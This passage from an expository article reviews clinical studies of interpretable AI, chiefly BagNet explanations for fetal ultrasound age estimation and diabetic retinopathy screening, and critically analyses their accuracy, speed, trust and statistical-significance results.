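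Of the last four measures in the table, only confidence rose significantly when the explanations appeared, and the rise was tiny. Agreement with the statement "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1, but neither change was significant.

The effect of the explanations varied widely between clinicians. Six clinicians' errors shrank, by up to 7.1 days, and four clinicians' errors grew, by up to 4.6 days. Those who said the explanations had helped tended to be the ones who improved. Nothing that Nicolson and colleagues knew about the clinicians beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit.

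Some of these changes probably come from persuasion rather than better judgement. The network's average error was 9.4 days, so clinicians who copied it would have done better than the group did at any stage. One clinician's estimates fell within the network's range 49% of the time without explanations and 98% with them, and their error dropped by 7.1 days. Another clinician went from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. That clinician said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". An explanation that persuaded people to copy the network would have reduced their errors here even if it didn't help them identify wrong predictions. Appropriate reliance comes closer to measuring whether they could identify them, and it hardly changed.

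### Screening for early eye disease

The second clinical study, *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), used a version of BagNet to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes causes to the retina. Early signs include microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that are easy to miss. The researchers trained the network with a penalty on the total size of the evidence in its heatmap, which pushes the evidence for most patches towards zero so that only a few stand out. The network classified 90.6% of the test images correctly, compared with 91.4% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

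Six ophthalmologists, three of whom co-wrote the paper, then judged whether retinal images showed the disease. They saw only the images in the first task, and also saw the network's prediction and confidence in the second. In the third, they were also shown up to 12 boxes around the patches with the most evidence. Each task had 60 images, split equally among healthy eyes, mild disease and moderate disease. Djoumessi and colleagues chose the images so that the network was right about exactly 75% of them.

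| | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all images (%) | 61.1 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| Correct, healthy eyes (%) | 56.7 | 84.2 | 81.7 |
| Correct, mild disease (%) | 48.3 | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| Time per image (seconds) | 15.2 | 15.9 | 11.7 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

The predictions raised the ophthalmologists' accuracy by 14.7 points, and the boxes raised it by another 2.8. As in the ultrasound study, only the gain from the predictions was significant. With predictions alone, the ophthalmologists were about as accurate as if they had accepted every prediction.

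The boxes had a clearer effect on speed. The predictions alone saved no time, but the average time fell from 15.9 to 11.7 seconds when the boxes were added, a statistically significant drop. Practice may explain some of it, because the boxes came in the third task. The analysis also treats the 360 judgements in each task as independent, although the same six people made them all. The p-values are therefore weak evidence that other ophthalmologists would save as much time.

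Djoumessi and colleagues conclude that the boxes helped most with difficult cases. For mild disease, accuracy was significantly higher with boxes than without any AI, whereas the prediction alone did not produce a significant gain. But adding boxes to the prediction raised accuracy from 61.7% to 73.3%, and that difference was not significant either (p = 0.13), though it is large enough to test with more readers. Their introduction gives the improvement for mild disease as 17.5%, but this is the gain for all images. The gain for mild disease was 25 points over working without AI, and about half of it came with the prediction alone.

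They also separated the images by whether the network was right. When it was right, they report that ophthalmologists were more accurate with the boxes than with the prediction alone (p < 0.0001), which is hard to reconcile with an overall gain of only about ten correct answers out of 360. When the network was wrong, they found no effect of the boxes on accuracy, and the ophthalmologists still decided faster. Djoumessi and colleagues take this as evidence that the network's errors did no harm, but each task had only 15 such images, or 90 judgements, so they could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

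### Checking a lesion or justifying an estimate

The two clinical studies had more similar results than their titles suggest. In both, predictions improved accuracy and explanations added little detectable benefit. Only the boxes in the retinal study saved time. In the ultrasound study, clinicians took 19.6 seconds per image with explanations and 17.2 without them, a difference that was not significant.

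This contrast may be due to the kind of help the explanations give. A box on a retinal image shows an ophthalmologist where to look. The ophthalmologist already knows how to recognize a microaneurysm and that it is a sign of the disease, so a glance at the box may settle the question faster than a search of the whole retina. The boxes were also accurate. In images that ophthalmologists had annotated, 94% of the boxes contained a marked lesion, compared with 66% of boxes made by applying Guided Backpropagation to the ordinary network.

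An ultrasound explanation is much harder to check. It shows that part of a fetal head resembles part of another head of known age, and presents the resemblance as a reason for the estimate. To verify this, a clinician would have to see the resemblance and know that it indicates age. Sonographers normally estimate age by measuring the head and comparing the result with a growth chart, so they have no training in judging age by appearance. One sonographer said that the boxes and heatmaps "often bore no relationship to the test image". Another couldn't understand why some explanations came from completely different stages of pregnancy.

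The task also helps to explain why BagNet did better with ophthalmologists than in HIVE. Participants in HIVE had to compare four similar heatmaps and work out which had the highest total. The ophthalmologists only had to decide whether any of a few marked places showed disease. They didn't need to know how the network added up its evidence, so the exactness of the explanation may have mattered less than whether it marked the right places. Djoumessi and colleagues did not test the readers with boxes from a post-hoc method or a separate lesion detector, so their study can't show that the benefit came from building the explanation into the network.

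Radiologists described a similar division in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, which compared three kinds of explanation for an AI system that judges how far a cancer has spread. One kind let them catch errors by checking individual lesions, but didn't let them evaluate how the system reached the overall stage. Another followed clinical reasoning more closely and produced the strongest trust, but took more mental effort.

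Results across medicine are just as mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review that defines explanations broadly, found 13 studies of their effect on performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and reduced it in two. Some of the studies in which trust fell had shown clinicians explanations of incorrect advice, so the loss of trust may mean that those explanations worked.

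A doctor may confirm that a highlighted lesion is real and still accept a wrong diagnosis. Djoumessi and colleagues showed two clinicians 30 images that the network had confidently but wrongly labelled as diseased. The boxes typically contained real abnormalities, such as microaneurysms, but too few or too mild for a diagnosis. A doctor who checked only whether each box contained a lesion would have agreed with the network. A lesion that the network misses gets no box, so the doctor has to search the rest of the retina to find it, and the boxes make it tempting to skip that search.
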